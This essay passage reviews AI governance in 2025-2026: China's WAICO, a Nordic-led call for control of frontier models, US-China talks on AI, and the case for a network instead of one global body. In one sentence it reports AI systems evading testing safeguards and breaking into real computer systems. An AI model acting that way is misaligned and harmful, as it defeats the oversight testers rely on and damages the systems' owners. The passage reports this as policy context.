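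A more moderate position is to put present harms first without dismissing other risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025, recommends spending most time and energy on urgent risks while preparing measures to protect people as AI approaches human intelligence. Those priorities were sensible in 2025, but the preparation has since become urgent too. In September 2026 a group of national leaders argued for mandatory testing, citing AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. These incidents were real, though far short of extinction. In this case at least, a warning about loss of control strengthened the argument for regulation, contrary to what Nature had predicted.

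### Should other countries join China's organisation?

In 2025 Nature turned from the risks of AI to who should govern them, with the editorial *China is leading the world on AI governance: other countries must engage*. Sixth Tone, a Chinese online magazine, reported that the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed an AI cooperation organisation, WAICO, at a conference in Shanghai that July. The editorial's claim that China was leading was somewhat overstated, because WAICO did not exist yet.

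A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with the UN Secretary-General present. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds Brazil, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa, and describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, a label that hardly fits signatories such as Russia, Serbia and Belarus. The United States, Britain and the European Union's members did not join.

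The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. China had just become the first of them to ratify the agreement creating it, as Brasil de Fato also reported in *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial de* (2026). The others had signed but had not yet made binding commitments.

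For a poorer country, the attraction is mostly practical. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Its companies offer strong models that anyone can download and run cheaply, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese state media also make a political argument. An opinion piece in China Daily (2025) expressed hope that such a body would let most of the world's people be heard alongside big technology companies, and CGTN (2025) presented it as a step from scattered declarations to working rules.

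Some outside experts see advantages too. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of opinions from a Slovak think tank on Asia, Veronika Blablová suggests that China may look like a steadier partner than the United States, which has abruptly changed its policy on foreign access to American models. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese models. Studies have found that the safeguards on some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those on Western ones, so stricter testing would benefit their users everywhere.

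The main objection concerns rights. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group Article 19, argues in the same collection that WAICO will make China's approach to governing AI seem normal. He thinks that approach gives governments control of information, with little regard for international human rights law. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, argues that Beijing mainly wants to catch up technologically and export illiberal values.

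Countries considering joining WAICO also have reason to doubt how much they will receive. Blablová finds little information about its funding or operation and suspects that it mostly repackages projects China already runs with individual countries. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models.

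The Strategist cites a precedent for failure, the treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries wanted it. The comparison is weak because the treaty would have required governments to give something up, while WAICO offers them training and technology, and 38 have already signed up.

In the editorial's title, Nature asked countries to "engage", which need not mean joining WAICO. Governments could attend meetings, compare safety tests and criticise drafts without endorsing Beijing's view of rights. That seems sensible, since many of their citizens will use Chinese models whatever their diplomats decide. It is harder to recommend that a democracy join until WAICO shows how its members will make decisions and whether they can overrule China, the host.

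### Did the world come together in 2026?

*This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (January 2026, vol. 649, p. 7) was more ambitious. It opened with figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that countries passed at least 30 AI-related laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024. US states passed 82 AI-related bills in 2024. Nature noted that poorer countries had passed few such laws, and that the US federal government was cancelling its own AI policy work and challenging the states' laws.

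The title was a demand rather than a forecast, so a disappointing year would not prove it wrong. Governments held more talks than before, but in separate groups. In February, New Delhi hosted a summit and the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel. WAICO followed in July without Western countries.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led an appeal on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess models before release, for governments to share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to "explore" a new international institution. This body would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

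Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at the start. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that the number of countries reached 26 within days, still without the United States or China. The number passed 30 by mid-October. The call is not binding, and its boldest demand, mandatory testing, is addressed to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' appeals but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

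The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, preferred to talk to each other. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement after the talks recorded this.

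So the world only partly came together. Kazakhstan and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the September call, so governments need not choose one camp. Both camps also insist on human control of AI: the September signatories did so in their call, Xi in his speech at the Shanghai conference, and China in its account of the November talks. But Chatham House points out that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies, which is not what the prime ministers of Norway or Canada mean. The incident channel may be more useful than the shared language, because two rivals can use it without agreeing on anything else.

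### One institution or many?

Some critics doubt that a single body would be best. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the September call's demands for testing but not its idea of a new global institution. He points out that nobody runs the internet as a whole. One organisation develops its technical standards, another coordinates its names and addresses, and regional registries allocate the addresses.

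Internet security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm, an early piece of malicious software, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, many countries and industries formed their own response teams. In 1990 the teams set up a forum to share what they learned. Komaitis wants national AI institutes to do the same, using methods similar enough that institutes in London and Nairobi can compare results. He adds that a researcher in Nairobi may spot problems with local languages that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

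There are Chinese sceptics as well. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, calls a unified framework for AI risk neither achievable nor necessary. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) reply in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites.

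Komaitis's network looks better for testing models and sharing incident reports. Much of it already exists, and it can keep working if one government leaves. It is less suited to checking whether rivals keep their promises. If the United States and China agreed to limit what their companies build, each would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would likely accept the word of the other's national institute. They would need inspectors they both trusted, and probably a treaty to give those inspectors access. The two governments have not yet published the guardrails that such inspectors would check.
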